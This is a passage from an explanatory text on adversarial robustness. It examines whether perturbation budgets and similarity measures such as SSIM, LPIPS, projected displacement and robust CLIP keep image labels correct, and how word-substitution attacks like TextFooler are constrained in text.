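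Using squared error and capping the loss raised the robust accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training from 48.39% to 49.63%, with almost no change in accuracy on unaltered images. For a larger network trained with a million generated images, the same changes raised accuracy on unaltered images from 85.97% to 88.61% and robust accuracy from 60.73% to 61.04%.

When testing, Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable label never changes inside the ball. They allow the label "dog" to become less certain, as in the 55% example, but not to change to "cat". Their method therefore handles images whose label people disagree about, but not images that people agree have a new label.

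Changed labels also matter for a well-known argument that robustness and accuracy conflict. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem with one clue that is right 95% of the time and hard to alter, and many faint clues that are almost always right together but that a small change can reverse. Any classifier that is at least 99% accurate on unaltered inputs is at most 19% accurate when an attacker can make that change. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attack doesn't produce proper adversarial examples, because reversing the faint clues changes which label is most probable. On that view, the model is right to change its answer and is marked wrong only because the altered input keeps its original label.

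### Separate treatment for kept and changed labels

Addepalli and colleagues also try to handle new labels. They designed their method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, for a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10. At that budget, they judge that some attacks leave the picture's content unchanged and others partly turn it into something else.

Simply raising the perturbation budget works badly. Increasing it from 8/255 to 16/255 in standard adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 81.12% to 64.93%, and robust accuracy at 8/255 from 48.58% to 46.21%. Part of the difficulty is that the training itself can fail. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 stopped reducing its own loss above about 16/255. An extended form of training solved that problem, but it doesn't correct the labels.

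Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training raises the perturbation budget gradually. Up to 12/255, it copies the source image's label in roughly the usual way, on the assumption that people can't see such changes. Above 12/255, in about the last quarter of training, it alternates between two steps.

The first step is for images whose label may have changed. The program attacks the source image $x$ with a budget of at least 16/255 to produce a strongly altered image $\hat{x}$, then shrinks the change to fit the current budget, which gives $x^*$. It trains the network to answer for $x^*$ with a blend of its own answers for the other two:

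$$\text{target for } x^* = \alpha\, q(x) + (1 - \alpha)\, q(\hat{x})$$

If the network assigns "dog" a probability of 90% for the source image and 20% for the strongly altered image, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 gives a target of 55%.

The second step is for images that should keep their label. The attack searches for a change that fools the network, with a penalty for increasing LPIPS, a perceptual distance calculated from a network's internal features. Training then requires the network to give the altered image the same answer as its source.

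Both steps use the network being trained in place of the oracle. Its predictions supply the new labels, and an averaged copy of it calculates the perceptual distance. The researchers justify this by pointing out that large attacks on robust networks tend to produce pictures that look like the wrong class to people too. But if the network makes a mistake about $\hat{x}$ that people wouldn't make, the first step trains it to repeat part of that mistake.

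They compared the method with AWP, a strong earlier defence that also perturbs the network's weights during training. For perturbations of up to 16/255, they mainly used two attacks that don't rely on the network's gradients, because they judged that these attacks usually don't change the image's correct label.

| CIFAR-10 network | Training | Unaltered | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Label-keeping attacks, 16/255 |
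|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | AWP | 80.47% | 49.87% | 27.20% |
| ResNet-18 | Oracle-Aligned | 80.24% | 50.88% | 29.56% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% | 30.87% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Oracle-Aligned | 85.32% | 58.04% | 35.31% |

The gains are consistent, but scores based on the original image's label can't fully test a method that is meant to depart from that label. When the researchers removed both special treatments from the smaller network, its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 80.24% to 77.16%, while its score under a strong gradient-based attack at 16/255 rose from 22.73% to 24.93%. That rise could mean that the network resisted harmless changes better, or that it wrongly kept the old label on more images. Telling these apart would require human labels for the attacked images.

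### A different radius for each image

If labels change at different distances for different images, training could use a different budget for each image. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that this distance depends on contrast. In their examples, attacks within the same budget changed the apparent class of low-contrast images but not of high-contrast ones.

Some researchers use their judgement to choose a budget for each dataset. *SORA* (2026) uses 8/255 for most datasets but only 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue, partly to avoid changing the true label.

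Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, calculate a radius for every training example from the distance to the nearest example with a different label:

$$r(x) = c \cdot \min_{i:\, y_i \neq y} \|x - x_i\|$$

If $c$ is at most ½, balls around differently labelled examples can't overlap. The program then draws random points from each ball, gives them the label of the example at its centre, and adds them to the training set.

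Here the nearest differently labelled example replaces the oracle, which works only if the data are dense near the border. In the earlier one-dimensional problem, the true label is a number's sign. If the training set contains 0.04 and its nearest negative example is −0.02, the radius is 0.03 and every copied label is correct. If the nearest negative example is −0.5, the radius is 0.27 and the ball extends well past zero, where the copied label is wrong.

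Photographs resemble the second case. Yang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.212 between CIFAR-10 classes, so with $c = 1/2$ every training image would get a radius of at least 0.106, or about 27/255. That is more than three times the usual budget and close to the 32/255 at which Tsipras and colleagues turned one class into another. On MNIST, the smallest radius would be about 0.37, but people already relabel some digits at 0.3.

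Chowdhury and Urner prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier using their method with $c = ½$ still becomes accurate as the dataset grows, provided each input has one definite label. The proof doesn't cover images that people disagree about. The number of examples it requires also grows exponentially with the number of values per input, so it offers no practical assurance for photographs.

The experiments used two-dimensional shapes and small tables of data, and set $c$ to ⅔, above the limit that guarantees separate balls. On one set of zigzag shapes, the error rate fell from 21.2% to 4.0%. On a heart-disease dataset it fell from 16.3% to 14.0%, but the error measured over each example's own ball rose slightly, from 34.7% to 36.0%.

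### Leaving the important pixels alone

The training method that Redgrave and Czajka proposed in 2025 restricts where the perturbation can go. Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training starts with a map $M$ that marks each value in the image as important (1) or unimportant (0). It generates an ordinary perturbation $r$ and erases the important part:

$$r' = r \cdot (1 - M)$$

The method was meant to let models learn from fragile but useful details that adversarial training normally destroys. It is also relevant to uncertain labels, because an image should be less likely to lose its label if the object in it is left unchanged.

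For photographs of birds, the researchers tried both outlines drawn by people and maps calculated by a network. The outlines give the method some human information, and each photograph needs only one outline, however many times training alters it. The calculated maps mark the smallest set of pixels that accounts for half of the network's sensitivity to the image. These maps can include background objects, such as a feeder beside a hummingbird.

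The table compares the method, using calculated maps, with standard adversarial training and PART. PART does almost the opposite of the method, reducing the perturbation outside the important regions. During testing, the attacker could change every pixel.

| CIFAR-10 network | Training | Unaltered | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial | 74.39% | 62.14% | 28.40% |
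| ResNet-18 | PART | 79.99% | 70.33% | 34.89% |
| ResNet-18 | Salient pixels untouched | 82.34% | 72.40% | 35.10% |
| WideResNet-34 | Standard adversarial | 83.85% | 75.96% | 45.52% |
| WideResNet-34 | PART | 78.48% | 68.73% | 33.84% |
| WideResNet-34 | Salient pixels untouched | 86.07% | 75.73% | 36.50% |

Protecting the important pixels improved both networks' accuracy on unaltered images, but at 8/255 the larger network's accuracy was 9 percentage points lower than with standard training. On the smaller network, the two opposite masks gave similar results at 8/255. Both masks weaken the training attack, which could explain some of the benefit whether or not the mask protects the label.

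The two sources of maps differ more clearly in the bird results. With a ResNet-50 network, human outlines gave 52.28% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 5.04% at 8/255. Calculated maps gave 57.21% and 1.64%.

The method assumes that only changes to the marked pixels can affect the label. That is reasonable for a bird against a blurred background, but not for handwritten digits. The strokes that turn a 3 into an 8 go on blank paper, which a map of the original ink would leave unprotected.

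## Can a better measure of similarity keep the label?

All of those remedies still measure changes with a pixel norm. Another option is to replace the norm with a similarity measure whose ball contains more images that share the source image's label and fewer that don't. Tramèr and colleagues' lemma means that a perfect measure would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, but an imperfect one could still improve on L2 or L∞.

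Most candidate measures predict how alike two pictures look, or whether people can see any difference. Neither prediction shows whether people would name a different object, since drivers can see graffiti on a stop sign and still read the sign. A measure of visibility can therefore guarantee that the label stays correct only for changes that people can't see.

### Structural similarity

SSIM, the score that Sharif and colleagues used to adjust their altered photographs, compares two pictures one small patch at a time and averages the results. For a patch of the source image $x$ and the same patch of the altered image $x^*$, the score is

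$$\frac{2\mu\mu_*+C_1}{\mu^2+\mu_*^2+C_1}\;\cdot\;\frac{2\sigma\sigma_*+C_2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_*^2+C_2}\;\cdot\;\frac{\sigma_{xx^*}+C_3}{\sigma\sigma_*+C_3}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\mu_*$ are the average brightness of the two patches, $\sigma$ and $\sigma_*$ are their standard deviations, and $\sigma_{xx^*}$ is the covariance, which is high when the same pixels are bright in both. The small constants $C_1$ to $C_3$ prevent division by zero. The three factors compare brightness, contrast and pattern. Identical pictures score 1, and the lowest possible score is −1.

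Raising a patch's average brightness from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers only the brightness factor, to about 0.98. Reversing light and dark around the average doesn't change the brightness or contrast factors, but it lowers the score to nearly −1.

SSIM carries some information about labels. In a study by Sharif and colleagues, people gave the original label far more often when the attack started from a high-SSIM picture than from a low-SSIM one, even at the same L2 distance.

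But the researchers also found pairs of pictures for which the score is badly wrong:

| Pair of pictures | SSIM | Same subject? |
|---|---|---|
| Two different animals | 0.89 | no |
| The first animal, with and without random noise | 0.77 | yes |
| A portrait before and after a face swap | 0.95 | no |
| The same portrait, with and without random noise | 0.87 | yes |
| A horse, before and after a slight shift or rotation | 0.36 | yes |

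Any SSIM threshold low enough to accept the noisy animal also accepts the different animal. The horse scores lowest because SSIM, like a norm, compares the pictures position by position. These are a few chosen examples, so they don't show how often SSIM fails, but they do show that no single threshold always separates images that keep their label from images that don't.

Combining measures doesn't necessarily help. If an altered image must have both a small change in norm and a high SSIM, the rotated horse is still excluded. If either is enough, the second animal is still accepted. Sharif and colleagues recommended that researchers also test altered images on people until someone finds a better measure.

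### Comparing what a network computes

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares the numbers that a neural network calculates on the way to its answer. A program computes it in four steps:

1. Run both pictures through the same image-recognition network and record the output of every layer. Each layer produces a grid, with a list of numbers at each position.
2. Rescale the list at each position to length 1.
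3. Divide each layer's numbers by the square root of the number of positions in its grid, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join all the numbers into one long list, $\phi(x)$, and take the ordinary straight-line distance between the two pictures' lists.

$$d(x, x^*) = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x^*)\|_2$$

The original version also weights the numbers to fit human judgements. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, left out the weights and used the distance to define a new kind of ball. The attacker may submit any image with $d(x, x^*) \le \varepsilon$, however much its pixels have changed. The ball was meant to approximate the set of all changes that people can't see.

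They tested the approximation on people recruited online. Participants saw a photograph for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then an altered version for one second. They then said whether the two pictures were the same. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. When the pictures were identical, people said "different" only 4.1% of the time.

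The average LPIPS distance for an attack correlated strongly with the share of people who noticed it, at 0.94 when LPIPS was computed with a network called AlexNet. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS did better than L2. The correlation is between averages over groups of images, so it doesn't show that LPIPS is accurate for individual images. The participants also never said what the pictures showed, so the study is evidence of how visible the attacks were, not of whether the images kept their labels.

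Searching this ball is harder than searching an L2 or L∞ ball because its shape depends on a network. The stronger of the paper's two attacks tries to make the classifier wrong, with a penalty proportional to any LPIPS distance beyond the budget. The researchers then used a faster version of this attack for adversarial training and tested the resulting models against attacks not used in training. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The spatial attack bends the picture slightly, the recolouring attack shifts its colours, and the JPEG attack alters the frequencies that a compressed image file stores. The last column counts only images that the model classified correctly under all five attacks.

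| Training | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| L∞ attacks | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 attacks | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| LPIPS attacks | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

Training on LPIPS attacks lowered accuracy somewhat on unaltered photographs and on L∞ attacks, but it made the model far more robust across all five attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best LPIPS-trained model resisted all four attacks tested on 27.8% of images. A model trained directly on those four attacks resisted them all on 21.4% of images and took about four times as long to train, but it was more accurate on unaltered images (84.0% compared with 71.6%).

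The likely reason is that nearly every image vulnerable to the L2 or spatial attack was also vulnerable to the LPIPS attack, while the sets of images vulnerable to the L2 and spatial attacks only partly overlapped. This makes an LPIPS ball better than a norm ball for training, at least for resisting several kinds of change at once. It's less clear whether an LPIPS ball is a better guarantee of the label, because the scores all use the source image's label. Against the LPIPS attack, the best models kept only 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. Some of those failures could be images that no longer fit the source label, and people would have to label them to find out.

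### When do people first notice a change?

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested measures of visibility more directly. Of the 32 papers they surveyed, 27 used pixel norms to limit attacks, and half of those did so because earlier papers had. Sen and colleagues asked whether any norm matches the point at which people start to see a difference, which psychologists call the just-noticeable difference.

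The researchers used three ImageNet photographs: a panda, a macaw and a cat. They changed each photograph in ten ways. Eight of the changes were simple patterns they designed. Each pattern altered between one and all 268,203 of the image's values, and changed every affected value by the same number of brightness levels. The other two changes came from standard attacks on a network. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change one step at a time and stopped when the picture first looked different from the original. They could also step back to check.

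The study recruited 68 people and kept 42. To catch people who weren't paying attention, it included four trials in which heavy noise suddenly appeared at step 20, and it excluded anyone who failed to stop within two steps of that point on all four.

If people's eyes worked like a norm, every just-noticeable picture would lie at the same distance from its original. The researchers could test this without choosing a norm in advance. Changing $s$ values by $a$ levels each gives a distance of

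$$\|r\|_p = a \cdot s^{1/p}$$

So if two patterns change the same number of values, people should notice both at the same $a$, whatever $p$ is. But when 288 red values changed in the cat photograph, people typically noticed at 62 levels if the changes were at random places and at 37 if they were around the cat's eyes.

On the panda, people noticed a change to a square in the middle at 6 levels but a change to the whole picture only at 9.5, perhaps because the edge of the square stood out. This is another contradiction, because any norm predicts that people will notice a change sooner if it affects more values.

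Three other measures also failed: SSIM, the earth mover's distance (the least work needed to turn one picture's distribution of brightness into the other's), and the distance between the two pictures in the last hidden layer of a network. On the macaw, the network distance when people first noticed a change was typically 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for one of the attacks. An attack is designed to disturb the network, so it changes the network's internal values a lot before a person sees any difference.

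To rank the measures, Sen and colleagues rescaled each one and calculated how much it varied across all the just-noticeable pictures. The pixel norm with $p = 3$ varied least. It gives more weight to concentrated changes than L2 does. In the earlier MNIST comparison, brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 and switching eight pixels to full ink were almost equal in L2. With $p = 3$, their sizes are 0.92 and 2, so the eight-pixel change is more than twice as large. But its 3-norm is the same whether the eight pixels form a pen stroke or are scattered across the image.

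The result doesn't contradict the 0.94 correlation, because three photographs are a small sample and the network distance in this study isn't LPIPS, which uses every layer and rescales the numbers. But it does show that a measure can do well on averages over several attacks and still be wrong about particular kinds of change.

The study also does not address which measure would best preserve labels. Sen and colleagues point out that people notice small changes to a picture well before they would classify it differently, and chose their method for that reason.

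### Measuring movement towards other classes

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, tried to predict whether a perturbation changes an image's true label, rather than whether it is visible. They call perturbations that change the label unsafe and those that keep it safe. Their measure, projected displacement, depends on the perturbation's direction as well as its size.

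Take a source image $x$ and an image $\tilde{x}$ from another class. Moving far enough from $x$ towards $\tilde{x}$ must change the label at some point, so this is an unsafe direction:

$$u = \frac{\tilde{x} - x}{\|\tilde{x} - x\|_2}$$

The threat of a perturbation $r$ is the distance it moves in an unsafe direction, divided by the distance $g$ at which the label changes in that direction. The measure takes the largest value over all unsafe directions:

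$$d(x, r) = \max_{u} \; \frac{\max(\langle r, u\rangle,\, 0)}{g(x, u)}$$

The inner product $\langle r, u\rangle$ is how far $r$ goes in the direction $u$. Suppose the label changes 5 units away in some direction $u$. A perturbation of size 6 has a threat of 1.2 if it points along $u$, 0.6 if it is at 60 degrees to $u$, and 0 if it is at a right angle to $u$.

If $g$ is exact, any perturbation that changes the label has a threat above 1. A perfect classifier therefore never fails within a limit of 1, which removes the problem that made it look bad under source-label error. But an exact $g$ requires knowing where every label changes, which only the labelling oracle could supply.

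The practical version uses training images. For each ImageNet class, a program picks 50 varied examples. It treats the line from the source to each example of another class as an unsafe direction, and it assumes that the label changes halfway:

$$g(x, u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\tilde{x} - x\|_2$$

The factor of ½ is a rule of thumb. With a factor of 1, a perturbation would reach a threat of 1 only after completely replacing the source with the other image, and the label would have changed before that point.

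A little algebra shows what the halfway rule amounts to. A perturbation has a threat of at most 1 exactly when, for every stored example $\tilde{x}$ from another class,

$$\|x^* - x\|_2 \;\le\; \|x^* - \tilde{x}\|_2$$

The altered image must be at least as close to its source, in ordinary L2 distance, as to any stored picture from another class. This measure improves on a fixed L2 ball by adapting the shape of the allowed region to the data around each image, but pixel distance still determines which class an image has moved towards.

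### Whole photographs are easier to tell apart than small edits

On ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues compared projected displacement with L2, L∞ and DreamSim, a distance that combines three networks and was tuned on human judgements of similarity. For safe changes, they applied 30 kinds of common damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths to 5,000 photographs. For unsafe changes, they replaced one photograph with another from a different class.

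No L∞ limit could exclude the replacements while allowing most of the damage. Both projected displacement and DreamSim could. The values for one photograph of a lionfish, at the highest strength of damage tested, show the pattern:

| Change | L∞ | Projected displacement | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different class | 0.90 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Out-of-focus blur | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
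| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 1.87 | 0.49 |
| Frost | 0.58 | 2.31 | 0.44 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 | 0.53 |

Under L∞, noise and a completely different picture get nearly the same score, while under projected displacement the different picture's threat is more than six times that of the noise. But snow, frost, fog and brightness all exceed the limit of 1, although the researchers count them as safe. They note that severe weather removes much of the useful content from a picture, so some of these images may have become ambiguous, but nobody asked people to label them.

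Projected displacement needs no trained network or human similarity judgements, so it can be used for data where people can't easily judge similarity. But it requires a lot of storage, about 7.5 billion numbers for the ImageNet examples.

The experiment's main weakness is that its unsafe changes were whole new photographs. An attack that makes a horse look like a dog leaves most of the horse picture in place, and the halfway rule can miss such changes. Chowdhury and Urner's radius has the same weakness. In the earlier example, with a source at 0.04 and its nearest negative example at −0.5, a move to −0.2 has a threat of 0.89, which counts as safe although the true label has changed. With the exact border, the threat would be 6.

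ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2 distance. An L∞ budget of 16/255 on a 224 × 224 picture allows an L2 change of at most 24.3, so the altered picture can be closer to another photograph than to its source only if the two photographs are within 48.7 of each other. A limit of 1 would therefore reject few of the images in the usual L∞ balls, even among those whose label an attack has changed. It can safely extend the allowed changes to heavy noise and blur, but it removes few of the invalid images already in the benchmark.

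When Muthukumar and colleagues tested robust ImageNet models, they used a much stricter limit, requiring both the L∞ distance and the threat to be at most 16/255, or about 0.063. The best model's accuracy rose from 25% to 32%, and another's rose from 4% to 17%. They took this as a sign that the new limit had removed unsafe changes. However, changes with a threat between 0.063 and 1 are safe by the paper's own theory, so the limit removed many that should have counted.

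Restricting the set of allowed images can never lower a model's robust accuracy. The program also ran a standard L∞ attack and then shrank the result to fit the new limit, instead of searching for the best attack within it. The researchers acknowledge that an attack adapted to the measure would often give lower accuracy. Human labels for the excluded images would show how much of the rise in accuracy came from removing images whose labels had changed.

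They also describe two refinements. One ignores changes outside the main object, but it has the same difficulty with pen strokes on blank paper as the masks used in training. The other gives more weight to changes towards a similar class, such as from one breed of dog to another. Neither made much difference to the models' scores.

By design, projected displacement also can't rank two safe changes by how similar they look, so it doesn't replace a perceptual distance. It isn't designed to detect images that belong to no class either. If a perturbation turns a picture into static without moving it towards any stored example, the threat stays low even though the oracle would return ⊥.

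### Attacks on the measures themselves

LPIPS and DreamSim rely on neural networks, which adversarial examples can fool. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) tested whether an attacker can exploit this. They used a dataset in which people judged which of two distorted versions of a picture was closer to the original. To avoid doubtful cases, they kept only the 12,227 examples on which everyone agreed.

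They then made changes too small to see to the version that people had preferred, until the measure rated the other version as closer. This worked on every measure they tested, including older ones such as SSIM that don't use a network. Changes computed to fool LPIPS also fooled other measures that the attacker had no access to.

These attacks make the measured distance between a picture and the original larger than the visible difference. If a measure with this fault defines the ball, some images that still look close to the original fall outside it. The benchmark then misses some mistakes, but the fault doesn't cause any image to be labelled wrongly.

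The opposite error is worse for labels, because it puts an image that looks nothing like the source inside the ball. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this error in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They used CLIP, a network that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers so that a picture and its caption get similar lists. They started from a grey image and adjusted its pixels until CLIP's numbers for it closely matched those for a real photograph. The result looked like noise to people but was very similar to the photograph by CLIP's measure, so a ball based on that measure could assign the photograph's label to noise.

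### Robust measures

Researchers have responded by making the measures resistant to attack. *R-LPIPS* (2023) applies adversarial training to LPIPS. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) uses a network that provably can't magnify differences, so a perturbation with an L2 size of 1 can't change the network's output by more than 1.

Croce and colleagues instead retrained CLIP. For each training image, an attack changes every value by up to 4/255 to push the new network's numbers $\phi$ as far as possible from the numbers $\phi_0$ that the original network gave the unaltered image. Training then reduces the gap:

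$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le 4/255} \;\|\phi_0(x) - \phi(x + r)\|_2^2$$

This needs no labels. The distance between two pictures is then $\sqrt{1 - s}$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity of their lists.

They tested the measures on two collections of human judgements about which of two pictures was more like a third. NIGHTS contains detailed synthetic pictures that differ in things like pose and shape, and BAPPS contains small patches of photographs with distortions. The attack could change the third picture by up to 4/255. The table shows how often each measure agreed with people.

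| Measure | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

On NIGHTS, the improvement is large, and robust CLIP also agreed with people more often than ordinary CLIP without an attack. This was unexpected, because robust classifiers usually lose some accuracy on unattacked images. On BAPPS, the attack still made even the best robust measure disagree with people about 70% of the time.

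Another of their experiments comes closer to copying labels. They sorted pictures into pornographic, borderline and harmless by giving each one the label of the most similar of 1,500 labelled pictures. Robust CLIP recognised 92.2% of pornographic pictures, and still recognised 75.0% when an attacker changed each pixel value by up to 8/255 to make them seem harmless. Ordinary CLIP fell from 91.6% to 4.2%. This robustness is useful for a filter, but a measure that misses about 8% of unaltered pornographic pictures can't by itself determine the correct label of an attacked picture.

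When the researchers repeated the grey-image experiment with robust CLIP, the resulting image contained recognisable content from the photograph instead of noise. This suggests that robust training makes it harder to find an image that is close to the photograph by the measure but looks completely different.

However, robust CLIP still depends on a pixel norm. It is trained on the assumption that every picture within 4/255 of a source should get the same numbers as the source, which is a form of the label-preservation assumption. The tests on human judgements also limited the attacker to small pixel changes. If a perceptual distance replaced the norm, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' attacks, the attacker could change the pixels by any amount that kept that distance small. Robustness at 4/255 doesn't guarantee that the measure would still agree with people when the pixel changes are larger.

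## What takes the place of a norm in text?

An attacker can change a picture by amounts too small to see, but the smallest edit to a text adds, removes or replaces a character, and a careful reader can spot it. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. Invisible characters are an exception, but a program can strip them out. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-written text, does this as a check. The safest argument for copying the original's label, that nobody can see the change, is therefore rarely available for text.

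Counting the edits doesn't solve the problem. Here is a sentence from an imaginary film review, with two altered versions:

| Sentence | Word edits | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| This film is worth your time. | 0 | positive |
| This film is not worth your time. | 1 | negative |
| Go and see it, because you won't regret the two hours you spend in the cinema. | 16 | positive |

The middle column gives the smallest number of words you must add, remove or replace to turn the first sentence into the one shown. The long version shares no words with the original, so it takes six replacements and ten additions. Any limit that allows this harmless rewrite also allows the reversal, and even a limit of one word allows a sentence with the opposite label.

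### Distance between meanings

Researchers therefore try to measure how much the meaning has changed. A sentence encoder is a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. The usual score for two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}$$

It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. If both lists have length 1, a little algebra gives

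$$\|u - v\|_2^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$$

For unit-length embeddings, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 keeps the new sentence's embedding within an L2 distance of 0.2 from the source sentence's embedding. This restores a norm, but the norm measures distance between embeddings rather than between the texts themselves. It can therefore keep the label unchanged only if the encoder places sentences with different labels far enough apart.

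Encoders often fail to separate a sentence from its negation. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) compared several sentences with "Global warming is real". A strong encoder gave "Global warming is a hoax" a similarity of 0.81, but gave only 0.78 to a sentence saying there is no doubt that it is real. This is probably because encoders learn each word from the words around it, and opposites tend to appear in similar contexts.

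A reversal of meaning can be even harder to detect in a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) uses a sentence saying that funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Negating the sentence gave a similarity of 0.98 to the original, higher than the 0.96 from changing the phrase to "may very well be available".

Training on negated sentences helps. After Truong and colleagues trained the same encoder this way, it scored the hoax sentence 0.39 and the paraphrase 0.85. On a test of matching two contrasting queries to the right documents, its success rate rose from 8.1% to 40.6%, where guessing would give 25%. The encoder is still too unreliable to decide a label.

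### Four kinds of limit

Most attacks combine several constraints, which Morris and colleagues sort into four kinds and illustrate with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?":

- **Meaning:** changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this constraint.
- **Grammar:** "Shall I compares thee" breaks it.
- **Overlap:** a limit on character edits rules out heavy misspelling, even if people can still read the line.
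- **Suspicion:** "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but a reader may suspect that someone has altered it.

Of the constraints on editing text, only the requirement to preserve meaning is there to protect the label, and it doesn't always do so. If a classifier has to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label. An edit can also remove some of a review's meaning and leave it plainly favourable. Whether an edit preserves the label therefore depends on what the classifier has to decide.

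### How TextFooler replaces words

TextFooler, an attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, shows how these constraints work in practice. It looks for a text $x^*$ that satisfies

$$f(x^*) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Sim}(x^*, x) \ge \varepsilon$$

This is the narrow definition of an adversarial example with a minimum similarity in place of a maximum distance. The attacker needs only the model's answers and confidence scores. The program works as follows:

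1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the model's confidence in the correct label changes. Rank the words by this effect, leaving out common ones such as "the" and "none".
2. For the highest-ranked word, list up to 50 candidates whose word embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with it. These embeddings come from a method that pushes synonyms together and antonyms apart. (Morris and colleagues give this threshold as 0.5.)
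3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
4. Try each remaining candidate in the sentence, and discard it if a sentence encoder scores the result below $\varepsilon$.
5. If any candidate changes the model's answer, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the source, and stop. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and move on to the next word.

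Step 4 may have a gap. The paper's description compares the new sentence with the source, but its pseudocode compares it with the sentence as altered so far. A program that followed the pseudocode could drift from the source one acceptable change at a time, like the faulty image attack that restarted each round from an already altered picture.

TextFooler reduced the accuracy of BERT, a leading language model at the time, from 86.0% to 11.5% on one-sentence film reviews by replacing about one word in six. Jin and colleagues had two native English speakers label a mix of original and altered sentences. The labels for 100 reviews altered to fool an older type of network matched the labels for the originals 92% of the time. For 100 examples from a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the labels matched 85% of the time.

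### When readers set the thresholds

Morris and colleagues re-tested TextFooler and an earlier synonym attack from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which had also reported support from a human study. They suspected that the wording of such studies mattered, because people tend to call two texts "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. So they asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten people recruited online rated each of 100 successful attacks for every combination of attack and dataset.

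TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the earlier attack 2.70, both well below 4, which stands for "agree". In one review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, and many readers would agree with the new label. In another review, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable". A program that only swaps words can't insert "not", but it can replace a negating word such as "hardly".

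The researchers then used people's ratings to choose stricter thresholds. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between whole texts, and added a grammar checker. The average meaning score rose to about 4 on the three review datasets they checked, and the attack mostly stopped working:

| Dataset | Attack success, original thresholds | Attack success, stricter thresholds |
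|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold caused most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the rate on the one-sentence reviews went back up to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% without the sentence threshold and 11.6% without the grammar checker.

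Some of the remaining successful attacks expose clear mistakes by the model. Changing "film" to "films" in a sentence that advises readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack made BERT classify the sentence as positive. But the low success rates don't show that BERT handles harmless changes well in general. Like a very small ε-ball, the strict thresholds exclude most of the texts that share the source's label, including any long paraphrase.

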